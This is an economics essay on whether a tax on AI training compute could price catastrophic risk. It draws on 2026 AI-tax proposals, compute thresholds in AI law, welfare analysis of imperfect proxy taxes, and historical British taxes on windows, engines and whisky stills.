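# Taxing Training Compute to Price Catastrophic AI Risk

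## What a training-compute tax is and what harm it is meant to price

A training-compute tax is a charge that a government would levy on the computation a developer uses to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model, so developers would pay more for larger training runs. The rationale is that more computation yields a more capable model, which puts other people at more risk, and that the developer doesn't compensate them for it. The tax would charge the developer for that risk.

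### External harm and the corrective tax

Suppose a restaurant cooks over wood in a shared courtyard. Lighting the oven for an evening costs the owner €40 in wood and wages, and the smoke costs the neighbours €10 in clothes they wash twice and windows they cannot open. On a quiet Monday the owner expects takings of €45 and lights the oven. The owner gains €5 and the neighbours lose €10, so together they are €5 worse off. The €10 is an external harm, a cost of an activity that falls on people other than those who choose it. If the town charges the owner €10 for each lighting, opening on Monday would lose €5, so the owner stays closed. The owner still opens on Saturday, when takings are €400, and the neighbours still put up with the smoke.

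Economists call such a charge a corrective tax, or a Pigouvian tax after Arthur Pigou, who argued for it in 1920 and used industrial smoke as one of his examples. The rate should equal the harm done by one more unit of the activity, as Faivre and Cen explain in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In the courtyard example, that is €10. At €2 the owner would still light the oven on Mondays, and at €500 the town would lose Saturday dinners worth far more than an evening of clean air. The tax works by changing the owner's decision to light the oven, so it works even if the neighbours receive none of the money. Compensating them would take a separate rule about where the revenue goes.

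A training-compute tax charges for computation in order to price the risk of catastrophe, much as a town might tax firewood because smoke is hard to meter. Computation is the tax base, the quantity on which the tax is charged, and also a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the harm.

### Why a possible catastrophe counts

Unlike the harm from pollution, an AI catastrophe may never happen, so the external harm has to be measured as an expected cost, which is the probability of the disaster multiplied by the damage. Suppose, for illustration, that one training run adds a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion. The expected cost is $10 million. If the company's owners and staff make up one in 100,000 of the people at risk, their share is about $100, plus the small chance of losing the company. The company keeps the model's profits but has no financial reason to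 count the rest of the $10 million when it decides how large a run to attempt.

Faivre and Cen, who work at Carnegie Mellon University, count catastrophic risk among AI's external harms because developers capture the gains while the risk spreads across society and future generations. By catastrophic risk they mean high-impact, irreversible damage, whether AI systems turn on humanity or people misuse them, for instance to develop biological weapons. They also count public fear and the precautions that follow from it as harms, even if no catastrophe occurs. These are a weaker reason to tax training, since fear probably depends more on headlines and marketing than on any quantity a developer could cut back.

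They concede that capability, probability and expected harm are all "inherently speculative" here, which makes the right rate hard to find. They also worry about prices in general, because firms may treat a tax as a fee and carry on. They think this matters most where money cannot undo the harm, as with unsafe AI development. After a catastrophe there may be nobody left to compensate, so any benefit from the tax has to come beforehand.

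### How developers make a model and count the work

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. In the first training stage, pretraining, the developer adjusts the weights so that the network gets better at predicting an enormous body of text or other data. The text is split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words and also the usual unit for pricing a model's use. Later stages make the model useful. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training process adjusts the weights to make successful behaviour more likely. Some developers also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Inference is running the trained model to produce answers or actions, and it continues for as long as anyone uses the model.

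Training a model is done through arithmetic on specialised chips, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single calculation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, both in pretraining and in later stages. It depends on the network's architecture and number of weights, the amount of data, how many times the data is reused, and the training algorithm (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). A chip performing 10^15 operations a second would take about 3,200 years to perform 10^26 operations (1 followed by 26 zeros), and ten thousand such chips would take nearly four months.

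At one dollar per 10^18 operations, a rate chosen only to simplify the arithmetic, a training run of 10^26 operations would be taxed $100 million. Inference would add nothing to the tax, however many people used the model.

### The AI taxes of 2026

Taxing AI became a live political issue in 2026, but little of the debate was about taxing training compute to price catastrophic risk. The fullest catalogue of ways to tax AI is *34 Ways to Tax AI* by Ramzanali (2026), who directs AI and technology policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, an American research centre. The options fall into six groups.

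| Group | Options | Examples | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres | 10 | Taxes on electricity, property, water or cloud computing | Operators, owners, investors, cloud providers |
| Chips | 2 | Computer equipment tax; chip tariff or export fee | Data-centre operators, chip importers and exporters |
| Data | 3 | Data tax; data broker tax | Model makers, platforms, data brokers |
| AI companies and products | 10 | Revenue tax; token tax; windfall profits tax | AI companies and business users |
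| Automation | 4 | Robot tax; layoff tax | Employers |
| General reforms | 5 | Value-added tax; higher corporate income tax | Businesses, investors, wealthy individuals, heirs |

None of the 34 is a tax on training operations. A chip tariff or a cloud computing tax would make inference more expensive as well as training. Ramzanali's reasons are largely fiscal. About three-quarters of US federal revenue comes from taxes on labour, so a shift of income from wages to capital would reduce that revenue. Other reasons are to make data centres pay for the costs they impose on their neighbours, to discourage layoffs and to limit corporate power.

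Politicians' plans follow a similar pattern. Senator Elizabeth Warren wants an excise on the energy that data centres use, and Representative Greg Casar wants a levy on tokens, according to Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026). Mallory McMorrow, a state senator in Michigan, would tax tokens in commercial use to pay for apprenticeships. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for a one-time tax on large AI companies, based on their stock, to start a public wealth fund. Senator Mark Warner would deny data centres an accelerated tax deduction, a change that the Tax Foundation, a research group, expects to raise $29.9 billion over ten years. Virginia's lawmakers approved what Faivre and Cen believe is the first US tax tied directly to data-centre electricity use. On 20 November, President Trump threatened "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build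 AI data centres abroad but gave no details, according to Broadband Breakfast's *U.S. Tech Companies that Build AI Data Centers in Other Countries* (2026). Such a tax would depend on the location of computing rather than the amount.

The common phrase "compute tax" can mislead. The economist Brian Albrecht, in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, points out that it combines a tax on the stock of hardware with a tax on the flow of its use. A training-compute tax is a narrow version of the second, because it applies only to training. In 2026 most people who used the phrase meant a broader tax aimed at protecting jobs. The Nobel laureate Simon Johnson backed a compute tax "to slow down automation", according to the Cato Institute (2026), which disagreed with him. At an International Monetary Fund meeting in October, participants debated taxing chips, computing power and AI services, also to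 slow the replacement of workers, according to the Thai business outlet Bangkokbiznews (2026).

AI taxes can usefully be divided by purpose, and Faivre and Cen name three: correcting harmful activity, redistributing gains and costs, and paying for oversight. The case for a corrective tax is stronger the closer its base is to the harmful activity, while the case for redistribution is stronger the closer the base is to profits. These purposes can conflict in practice, because a finance ministry that wants revenue hopes the taxed activity will continue, whereas a corrective tax has partly succeeded when developers cut back. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, complain that lawmakers jumped to "which tax?" before deciding what they wanted to achieve.

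As of early December 2026, no jurisdiction is known to levy a tax on training operations, and none of these surveys records a formal proposal for one. Gordon and Patel mention proposals to tax the computing power "to build or use AI models", but these would cover inference as well as training. Faivre and Cen come closest when they suggest, in passing, frontier training compute as a possible base for a tax that funds oversight. They lean towards taxes on unusually high profits to address the catastrophic risks of large models, but admit that such taxes do not price any particular harm at the margin.

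Because nobody has put a training-compute tax into a bill, critics have mostly addressed broader taxes on AI compute. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, from ITIF, a Washington think tank on technology policy, makes four objections. Two of them, that the tax would do little for the tax base and that mass unemployment is unlikely, don't apply to a tax on catastrophic risk. The objection about lost productivity does apply, so supporters of a corrective tax have to show that the harm it avoids is worth more. The objection that investment would move abroad is stronger here than in ITIF's own argument. If a dangerous training run moves abroad, the country loses revenue and jobs, as it would with any data centre, but keeps most of the risk because a catastrophe could cross borders.

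### Where the law already counts operations

Lawmakers already use training compute to decide who must follow safety rules, rather than to set a tax. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk" unless its developer shows otherwise. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These rules have applied since 2 August 2025, and enforcement began a year later (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025, updated October 2026). The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a company up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Amendments the EU adopted in May 2026 postponed other parts of the Act,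 chiefly the rules for high-risk systems.

California set its threshold ten times higher. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, including later stages of training. They must report critical safety incidents, and the larger ones must publish a safety framework. The law also protects whistleblowers. A year after it passed, the state was still working out how to implement it, which is the subject of *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026). On 18 September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draft recommendations on mandatory independent checks, and the US Justice Department has a task force that targets California's AI laws (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). New York and Illinois also have frontier-AI laws, which the American Enterprise Institute's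 *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's.

A proposed federal cutoff of 10^25 operations is now also in dispute. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on 30 November that it is about a hundred times below the roughly 10^27 operations of leading models and would burden smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

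None of these thresholds sets a price per operation. A developer just past one has the same duties as a developer with ten times the compute. A tax designed the same way would have a notch, a point where a slight increase in the tax base makes the bill jump. If the tax applied to every operation once a run passed 10^26, a single extra operation would add $100 million to the bill at the rate used above. Taxing only the operations beyond the threshold would remove the jump. Faivre and Cen call size cutoffs "brittle" and expect firms to restructure around them.

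### The case for compute as a base

Governments use the number of training operations because the alternatives are harder to work with. In Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*, one person asks what counts as one robot, then says, "If you can't identify the base of a tax, you're in trouble." Operations are comparatively easy to define and count, though the exact rules matter for collection. Sastry and colleagues add that large training runs are hard to hide, since they often need thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of power. Unlike data, algorithms and finished models, chips are physical objects that can't easily be copied and shared, and a handful of firms dominate key steps in making them. Few companies can afford the largest runs, so the taxpayers would mostly be frontier developers, which train models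 at or near the highest capability of the day.

Timing may be the strongest argument for taxing training compute. Before a large run starts, a developer settles the design, the amount of data and the number of chips, and can estimate the number of operations from them. Developers can test what a model can do only once it exists. Faivre and Cen argue that a corrective tax should fall on something the taxpayer can still reduce, and that it should fall close to production when harm starts there and is hard to reverse. Training compute meets both conditions. A tax also has a political advantage in the United States, where Congress can pass tax measures by simple majority through budget reconciliation, while most safety legislation needs sixty votes in the Senate.

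These reasons explain why a tax office could use the number, but they give little evidence about whether it tracks dangerous capability, meaning the ability to contribute to mass harm, such as by helping with biological weapons, carrying out large cyberattacks or acting outside human control. Sastry and colleagues, who make the best case for governing compute, raise doubts about this themselves. Algorithmic efficiency, the amount of capability that a given quantity of training compute produces, rises as methods and data improve. Some narrow models may also be dangerous despite using little compute. Researchers can check part of the relationship with a capability index, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks into one score, though a general score doesn't measure danger. The courtyard's firewood tax works only as well as firewood predicts smoke. A compute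 tax likewise depends on how much more dangerous a model becomes when its developer uses ten times as many operations to train it, and on whether that relationship holds from year to year.

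## How much a tax on a proxy can achieve

A tax achieves less when its base is only loosely tied to the harm. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, mostly for traffic and car exhaust. They can quantify the loss when they have data on both the harm and the proxy.

### The best rate, with and without a measure of harm

The corrective rule from the courtyard example is t = H, where t is the tax per unit of compute and H is the expected harm that the last unit does to other people. A developer adds compute until the expected return on one more unit, B, falls to its cost plus the tax, C + t. Society would want the developer to stop where B equals C + H. If risk climbs steeply with scale, the last unit does more harm than the average one, so the tax per unit should exceed the average harm per unit.

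The formula assumes that the government knows H for everyone it taxes. If a unit of compute does $1 of harm in one developer's hands and $9 in another's, the ideal tax charges the first developer $1 and the second $9. *Direct Versus Indirect Remedies for Externalities* (Green and Sheshinski, 1976) treats as an established result that the full optimum generally needs different rates for different people. A government that can't tell people apart has to charge them all the same rate.

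Diamond's *Consumption Externalities and Imperfect Corrective Pricing* (1973) shows that the best uniform charge for a congested facility, such as a busy road, is a weighted average of the harms that different users cause. The weights depend on how strongly each user responds to price. Suppose one AI developer causes $1 of harm per unit of compute and another causes $9. If they respond equally to a tax on compute, the best uniform rate is $5. If the $1 developer cuts back four times as much as the $9 developer, the best rate falls to $2.60, because a higher rate would mainly deter the developer who does little harm. This could easily happen in AI, where the companies with the most dangerous models may also have the most money and so respond least to the tax.

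### Measuring the loss

Suppose the tax office has to set the charge on each product from one trait it can see, such as a car's fuel rating or a model's training compute. Jacobsen, Knittel and colleagues (2018) found a simple way to score such a tax in *The Use of Regression Statistics to Analyze Imperfect Pricing Policies*, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2020. An ordinary regression of harm on the trait fits the straight line that minimizes the sum of the squared gaps between each product's actual harm and the harm the line predicts. Under certain conditions, that line is also the best tax schedule available, and the economic loss from using it is proportional to that sum.

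The loss from an error in the charge grows with the square of the error. If a charge is too high, doubling the excess doubles both the number of purchases it wrongly deters and the average net value of those purchases to society.

R² is the share of the variation in harm between products that the line accounts for. It runs from 0, when the trait doesn't help predict harm, to 1, when every point lies on the line. Jacobsen and colleagues proved that R² is also the share of the ideal tax's gain that the proxy tax achieves, when both gains are measured from a flat tax that charges every product the average harm. The percentage can be very different if the gains are measured from a world without a tax.

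They tried the method on carbon dioxide from cars and light trucks. American fuel-economy standards work roughly like a tax that rises with a vehicle's official fuel consumption per mile, but total emissions also depend on how many miles the vehicle travels over its lifetime. Using odometer readings from California's smog checks, they found that vehicles with the same rating had very different lifetime mileage, and the R² was 0.29. For the 1990 model year, with carbon dioxide priced at $40 a ton, they estimated that an ideal charge on each model would gain about $3.5 billion and a charge based on fuel ratings about $0.8 billion.

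A noisy proxy did much better in the same paper. US regulators were still setting fuel-economy standards with a laboratory test from 1978, although a more accurate test had replaced it on consumers' labels in 2008. The old test understated lifetime fuel costs by $500 to $4,250, depending on the vehicle. A policy based on the old ratings still kept more than 95% of the gain, provided the regulator corrected for the average error, because the remaining errors were small compared with the differences in fuel use between vehicles.

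The two car results suggest that modest errors in counting operations would hardly matter for a compute tax, but leaving out a major cause of danger would. In the car case, fuel ratings missed lifetime mileage entirely. For AI, the missing causes might include the training data, the safeguards and who can access the model. A plausible proxy can also be nearly useless. The cost of generating electricity changes by the hour, and Jacobsen and colleagues found that a tariff with a separate price from 2 to 6 p.m. would capture only 4% of the gain from pricing every hour at its cost.

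### Four models and one line

Suppose developers train four types of model, using 1, 2, 3 and 4 units of compute. The expected harm from one model of each type is $100 million, $700 million, $200 million and $1,000 million. The best-fitting line, in millions of dollars, is −50 + 220x, where x is the number of units. It gives the charges below.

| Compute (units) | Expected harm ($m) | Charge ($m) | Error | Loss over ten years ($m) |
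|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 170 | Overcharged by 70 | 25 |
| 2 | 700 | 390 | Undercharged by 310 | 480 |
| 3 | 200 | 610 | Overcharged by 410 | 840 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 830 | Undercharged by 170 | 145 |

The last column assumes that, without a tax, developers would train 20 models of each type over ten years, and that every $100 million of tax per model deters one model of each type. Overcharging the three-unit type by $410 million deters about four models whose benefits would have exceeded their harms by an average of $205 million each. Undercharging the two-unit type lets through about three models whose harms exceed their benefits by an average of $155 million each. Raising the rate would deter more of the worthwhile models, and lowering it would let through more of the harmful ones, so no change in the rate can fix both errors.

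The compute tax loses about $1.5 billion in total. A flat charge of $500 million per model, the average harm, would lose $2.7 billion, and the ideal tax would lose nothing. The compute tax therefore recovers $1.2 billion of a possible $2.7 billion, or 45%, which matches the line's R² of about 0.45. The −50 in the formula is a $50 million rebate per model, which a real tax would probably leave out. Leaving it out would make little difference, since a plain charge of $203 million per unit also loses about $1.5 billion.

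With no tax, the loss in this example would be $7.7 billion. Measured from that baseline, the compute tax achieves 81% of the ideal gain and the flat charge achieves 65%. Developers pay no such charge today, so the 81% is the better guide to whether the compute tax would be worth having. The 45%, which is measured from the flat charge, is more useful for deciding whether the tax office should count operations or charge the same fee for every large model.

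Some studies of car pollution report high percentages partly because they measure gains from a no-tax baseline. Fullerton and West (2010), in *Tax and Subsidy Combinations for the Control of Car Pollution*, matched 1,261 people and their cars in a 1994 American spending survey with Californian data on emissions. They found that, starting from no tax, a petrol tax alone would achieve 62% of the gain from an ideal tax on emissions. Adding taxes on engine size and a car's age raised the figure only to 71%. *Can Taxes on Cars and on Gasoline Mimic an Unavailable Tax* (Fullerton and West, 1999) helps to explain why the combination falls short. It showed that if all drivers were alike, taxes on petrol and engine size plus a subsidy for pollution-control equipment could match an emissions tax exactly. When drivers differ, an exact match would require a petrol tax rate that depends on the car.

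A proxy tax can score poorly even when compared with no tax at all. Knittel and Sandler (2018), in *The Welfare Impact of Second-Best Uniform-Pigouvian Taxation*, found that the best uniform petrol tax would remove less than a third of the economic loss from car pollution. They attribute this to differences between drivers, both in the harm they do and in how they respond to price. Estimates for petrol differ as widely as 62% and less than a third, even though economists can measure both the fuel and the emissions, so any single percentage for compute deserves suspicion.

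### Where AI breaks the assumptions

Jacobsen and colleagues assume that a tax doesn't change each product's harm per unit. That is roughly true of a given model of car. But a developer facing a compute tax could use fewer operations, spend more on data and algorithms, and pay less tax on an equally dangerous AI model. The tax would then have raised the harm per operation.

They also assume no technological change and don't model new products, so their result applies to the short run. AI developers release new models every few months, and algorithmic efficiency keeps rising. Suppose every type in the example came to need half as much compute for the same harm while the tax schedule stayed the same. The average charge would fall from $500 million to $225 million, and the loss would grow from $1.5 billion to $3.3 billion, which is worse than under the flat charge. A tax office that noticed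 could restore the old result by doubling the rate per unit, because compute would have fallen by the same proportion for every type and R² would not have changed. If efficiency improved faster for some types than for others, R² would change too, and no adjustment to the rate would fully restore the old result.

Sammet and Wale, who proposed a corrective tax on training at an AI-governance hackathon, argue that the tax should rise in proportion to compute. A tax that rose more steeply for the largest training runs might fit today's danger better, but they argue that a proportional tax would remain more effective if developers learned to train with less compute. They imagine a model so dangerous that the government sets its fee at $1 trillion, and a developer who then finds a way to reach the same capability with half the compute. A proportional fee would fall to $500 billion, which still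 nobody could afford, while a fee on a steep enough curve might fall to $1 million.

Buyers and developers must also respond smoothly and proportionally, which is doubtful when a handful of companies make a few very large decisions a year. The size of the tax error must also be unrelated to how readily people switch between products. R² overstates what the tax achieves if people mostly switch between models with similar compute, and understates it if they mostly switch between models with similar tax errors. This mattered little for cars. When Jacobsen and colleagues let similar cars compete more closely, the share of the ideal gain stayed between 19% and 27%, compared with 24% in their central case.

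The most serious gap is that a regression of harm on compute needs an estimate of harm for each model, and nobody has one for catastrophe. If the estimates were only noisy, the fitted line would still be right on average, and R² would come out too low. But estimates of catastrophic risk are more likely to err together, since they rest on the same few guesses about how AI might go wrong. If all of them were double the true values, R² would not change, but the tax would be double what it should be. In the four-model example, a plain charge at double the best rate leaves society no better off than having no tax, and any higher rate leaves it worse off. So a high R² is little evidence that the tax would help unless the risk estimates are also roughly right on average.

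### Harm that depends on who is first

Catastrophic risk may not add up product by product the way carbon dioxide emissions do, where twice as many identical cars emit twice as much. The tax that Sammet and Wale proposed would rise with the amount of training data and the number of weights, which together largely determine training compute. A reader who commented on the proposal thought carbon was a misleading comparison, because the first company to train a new generation of model advances the frontier for everyone, and each company that follows with something similar or weaker adds less risk. Once a stronger model is out, the commenter argued, charging $1 billion to train one at the level of ChatGPT would not affect the risk either way.

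The commenter suggested instead a tax base that moves with the size of the leading model. For example, a levy could apply only to models with at least 30% as many weights as the leading one, and rise with size above that threshold. This would spare developers whose models fall below the threshold, but the tax office would need to know the size of the leading model, which its developer may keep secret.

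The commenter admitted that the argument rests on an intuition that relative size matters more than absolute size. That intuition fits some dangers better than others. Racing between companies probably depends on the leader. Misuse depends more on how many people can access a model and how well its safeguards hold, so a trailing company that publishes its model's weights could do more harm than a careful leader.

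A corrective tax charges each developer for the harm it adds, which can be close to zero even when the developers together cause a large harm. Suppose two developers will reach the same dangerous capability in the same month, and the expected harm is $500 million once anyone reaches it. If one stops, the other still gets there on time, so each adds almost no harm and owes almost no tax. If both stopped, the world would avoid the whole $500 million. Charging each developer $500 million might stop them both, but if they went ahead anyway, they would pay $1 billion in total for $500 million of expected harm.

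Corrective taxes work best when there are many independent polluters, each adding a little. The commenter guessed that fewer than five firms could realistically win the race to artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most tasks), and for so few firms preferred an international permit for any model above a set level. A permit avoids the puzzle about marginal harm, because the issuing body can look at all the developers at once.

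### Is compute the wrong thing to tax?

Albrecht has a more basic objection that would apply even if compute tracked danger perfectly. Compute is an intermediate good, something firms use to make other things. Drug companies, weather services and fraud detectors rely on it, so taxing it raises their costs. Albrecht draws on a theorem from Diamond and Mirrlees's *Optimal Taxation and Public Production I* (1971), which he sums up as advice to keep production as efficient as possible and then redistribute from what it yields.

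Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, apply the same theorem to several proposed AI taxes. They conclude that, as long as humans remain the main consumers, taxing AI services at the point of final use is better than taxing compute. Their summary of advice on compute taxes would exempt AI development altogether, which is the activity a training-compute tax would charge.

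Korinek and Lockwood argue against compute taxes as a way to raise revenue. They accept the standard lesson of tax theory that taxing harms to others can make the economy more efficient, but add that such taxes can raise only limited revenue. In a footnote, they set aside taxes meant to correct harms from AI development, including existential risk, so their argument doesn't apply to a compute tax meant to price catastrophic risk.

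The exception justifies charging only for the harm, and a compute tax tracks the harm only as well as compute predicts it. In the example, the developer of the three-unit model pays $410 million more than the harm the model does, and Albrecht's complaint holds for that excess. A hospital or weather service that would have used the model is penalized for a risk it doesn't create.

The exception also depends on where the harm arises. Murty (2018), in *Some principles for corrective taxation of externalities in a second-best world*, found that when harm comes from consumption, inputs to production should still not be taxed. If the danger of AI lies mainly in what people do with finished models, her result supports taxing use. The case for taxing training would then rest on the irreversible harms for which Faivre and Cen favour a charge close to production.

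Albrecht doubts the harm argument itself. He worries that people can claim an external effect for anything they like, and points out that compute may also have external benefits. Companies learn from one another's training runs, and a general-purpose technology helps inventors who have no connection to its makers. The right rate for a single tax on compute is the harm minus these benefits, which could be negative. If a training run risked $220 million of damage to outsiders and gave them $250 million of free know-how, the right rate would be a subsidy of $30 million. Albrecht doesn't press the case for a subsidy, because nobody knows how to set one well, and he allows that some of the learning may stay inside the chipmaker Nvidia, where it isn't an external benefit. Nobody has measured either the harm or the benefits.

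## What happened when governments taxed stand-ins: windows, engines and stills

An R² measures how closely a proxy tracks its target at one moment. Once a government taxes the proxy, people have a reason to change that relationship by cutting what the tax office counts while keeping what they care about. This happened when British governments taxed windows, car engines and whisky stills. Officials could measure all three easily, but people found a different way around each tax.

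### Windows and the value of a house

In 1696 William III needed money for a war with France and a costly recoinage, and he wanted households to pay according to their wealth. A house was a fair sign of wealth, but valuing every house would have been slow and contentious, so the Crown taxed windows. An earlier tax on fireplaces had caused great resentment because collectors had to come indoors to count them, but they could count windows from the street, as Oates and Schwab (2015) explain in *The Window Tax*.

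Windows were a loose measure of a house's rent from the start. Adam Smith pointed out that a country house with a rent of £10 might have more windows than a London house with a rent of £500. Counting windows also caused disputes, and in 1848 a Cambridge professor paid tax on a hole in his coal cellar wall.

Between 1747 and 1757, households with nine windows or fewer paid nothing. Those with 10 to 14 windows paid 6 pence a year for each window, those with 15 to 19 paid 9 pence, and those with 20 or more paid a shilling (12 pence). The rate applied to every window in the house, so the schedule had notches, or jumps in the total bill, at 10, 15 and 20 windows. The tenth window raised the bill from nothing to 5 shillings a year, when average annual income was a little under £20 (400 shillings).

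Oates and Schwab collected tax records from this period for 496 houses, most of them in Ludlow, a market town near the Welsh border. The table shows the houses on either side of each notch.

| Windows | Window tax per year | Share of houses |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing | 4.2% |
| 9 | Nothing | 18.8% |
| 10 | 5 shillings | 4.2% |
| 13 | 6s 6d | 6.0% |
| 14 | 7 shillings | 17.7% |
| 15 | 11s 3d | 1.6% |
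| 18 | 13s 6d | 3.4% |
| 19 | 14s 3d | 6.5% |
| 20 | £1 | 1.0% |

Economists call this crowding just below a notch "bunching". Oates and Schwab could test for it again because Parliament extended the tax in 1761 to houses with eight or nine windows. Among 170 houses in Wiltshire and Hampshire over the next few years, 27.4% had exactly seven windows, compared with 3.0% in the earlier sample. The two samples come from different parts of the country, but local building styles are unlikely to explain a spike exactly at the new limit.

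People lowered their tax by bricking up windows or building houses with few of them. One apartment building in Edinburgh had a whole floor of bedrooms with no windows. City tenements were especially dark because assessors counted a whole building as one house and charged the landlord. At 1747 rates, two six-window flats in one building would have owed 6 shillings in total, while two six-window cottages would have owed nothing.

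Such changes create an excess burden, a loss to taxpayers beyond the money the government collects. A household that bricks up its tenth window pays no tax and lives in a darker house, so its whole loss is excess burden. To estimate the total, Oates and Schwab simulated 1,000 households and adjusted the model until it roughly reproduced the bunching in the records. In the simulation, the tax cut the average house from 16.2 windows to 14.1 and moved almost 30% of households to a number just below a notch. For those households, the excess burden equalled 62% of the tax they paid. Across all households it was 13.4% of revenue, and raising a little more money would have added an excess burden equal to 23% of the extra.

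They call the estimate rough because they had no independent evidence on how strongly households responded to the price of a window, so they chose the value that best fitted the records. The estimate also covers only what windows were worth to a house's occupants, which leaves out harm to anyone else. In 1781 a doctor traced a typhus outbreak in Carlisle to a house where six poor families had closed up every window they could spare, and 52 people in the town died. Medical officers petitioned against the tax in 1846, and Parliament repealed it in 1851.

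A compute tax with a notch would probably cause sharper bunching than the window tax did, because a developer can estimate a run's operations in advance and stop just short of the threshold. If the tax were $1 per 10^18 operations, it could apply to the whole run once it reached 10^26. A developer planning 1.1 × 10^26 operations could then save $110 million by cutting the run by just over 9%, which would hardly change the risk. The window tax would have caused much less bunching if it had exempted the first nine windows, because the tenth would then have cost 6 pence instead of 5 shillings.

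### Cylinder width and the power of a car

In the early twentieth century the British government wanted owners of powerful, expensive cars to pay more road tax. It also wanted to protect British manufacturers from Ford's Model T, which was larger and more powerful than British cars at the same price. Measuring an engine's power takes a test, but measuring its cylinders takes only a ruler. At the government's invitation, the Royal Automobile Club (RAC) devised a formula around 1910:

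taxable horsepower = D² × n ÷ 2.5

Here D is the bore, meaning the width of each cylinder in inches, and n is the number of cylinders.

The formula was based on sound engineering. An engine's power depends on the pressure on its pistons, their area and the speed at which they move. The RAC assumed typical values for pressure (90 pounds per square inch) and piston speed (1,000 feet a minute). That left only the area, which depends on D² and n, and dividing by 2.5 converted the result into horsepower. The stroke, the distance a piston travels, dropped out because at a fixed piston speed a longer stroke means fewer strokes a minute.

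Designers had no reason to keep to the assumed values. The formula rates a four-cylinder engine with a bore of 2.5 inches and a stroke of 4 inches at 10 horsepower. Narrowing the bore to 2.24 inches and lengthening the stroke to 5 inches cuts the rating to 8 but keeps the volume of the cylinders the same. British manufacturers built engines with narrow bores and very long strokes, and also raised the pressures and speeds that the formula treated as fixed.

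Cars' actual horsepower soon exceeded their taxable horsepower. In 1924 the Austin Seven, named after its 7 taxable horsepower, produced 10.5. By 1935 the Standard Flying Twelve produced 44, nearly four times its rating. The 1938 Alvis 12/70 was named after its 12 taxable and 70 actual horsepower. These are single models, not averages, and engines would have improved without the tax, but the tax influenced which improvements manufacturers chose.

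Manufacturers offered Sevens, Eights, Nines, Tens and so on to fit the tax classes, though fewer and larger engines would have been cheaper to make. Overhead valves improved fuel economy and performance but generally needed a wide bore, so many manufacturers kept to an older layout. Small British cars sold well in the United States at first after the Second World War, until buyers found that long-stroke engines wore out quickly at highway speeds.

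Britain abandoned the formula on 1 January 1947, partly because manufacturers needed roomier cars to export. For a year it taxed cars by the total volume of their cylinders, and then it charged the same amount for every car. Many British cars of the 1950s still had the old design of long, narrow cylinders.

Taxing engines by cylinder volume, as Germany had done since 1906, prevents the workaround British designers used but allows others. After the 1973 oil crisis, Italy heavily taxed cars with engines above 2,000 cubic centimetres, and manufacturers responded with turbochargers, which force more air into the same cylinders. From 1998 to 2020 France based its car tax on maximum engine power and carbon dioxide emissions.

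A developer who responded to a compute tax by spending less on computing operations and more on data and algorithms would be acting much like British engine designers. The gap between the tax and its target would be harder to see with AI, though, because tests of a model's danger are much less certain than tests of an engine's power. Anyone could put an engine on a test bench, and some manufacturers advertised the result in the names of their cars. Even so, Britain kept its formula for more than twenty years after the Austin Seven exceeded its rated power by half.

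### Still capacity and the output of whisky

The British government had taxed Scottish spirits for most of the eighteenth century, and it wanted to tax distillers on how much they made. In 1784 Parliament put a duty of 5 pence on each gallon of wash, the fermented liquid that goes into a still. Officials assumed that 100 gallons of wash would make 20 gallons of spirits, so the duty came to 2 shillings and a penny per gallon of spirits, according to *The Politics of Whisky* (1997). To collect it, officials had to watch production closely, and distillers complained about watchmen in their still houses day and night.

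In 1786 Parliament replaced this duty in the Lowlands, where the largest distilleries were, with an annual licence fee per gallon of still capacity. A still's capacity was much easier to check than its output. The main scholarly account, Glen's *An Economic History of the Distilling Industry in Scotland, 1750-1914* (1969), draws on parliamentary reports of 1798 and 1799. Glen found that officials had assumed a Lowland still would process one batch every 24 hours, or seven a week. The reference work *Spirits and Distilling* gives about four a week, which matches the figure Glen reports for 40-gallon Highland stills.

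Popular histories also disagree about the first Lowland rate. *Mothers of Scottish Invention* (Middleton, 2019) gives 30 shillings per gallon of still, while Kennetpans' *1786 Wash Act* gives £2 10s. Glen gives the later rates as £3 in 1788, £9 in 1793, £18 in 1795 and £54 in 1797.

Parliament kept raising the rate because distillers kept working faster. Licence holders paid by the size of the still and owed nothing extra for another batch, so they saved tax by emptying and refilling it as often as possible. They built wide, shallow stills that boiled quickly, one only 3 or 4 inches deep. Glen cites an 8-gallon still that workers could empty and refill in under five minutes. At that pace it would have processed almost 290 batches a day, while the excise had assumed one batch a day. Whisky Magazine puts the record at 480 a day.

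The rising rate achieved little, as figures from Fife show. Around 1800 four distilleries there had only 214 gallons of still between them and made more than 200,000 gallons of spirits a year. If 100 gallons of wash yielded 18 gallons of spirits, as Scottish distillers claimed, the four distilleries were filling their stills about 100 times a week. They paid £21,852 in duty, which was only about 2 shillings per gallon of spirits but about £100 per gallon of still, so the licence rate had presumably risen again after 1797. In less than twenty years that rate had risen at least fortyfold, but the tax on a gallon of spirits was roughly what Parliament had set out to collect in 1784.

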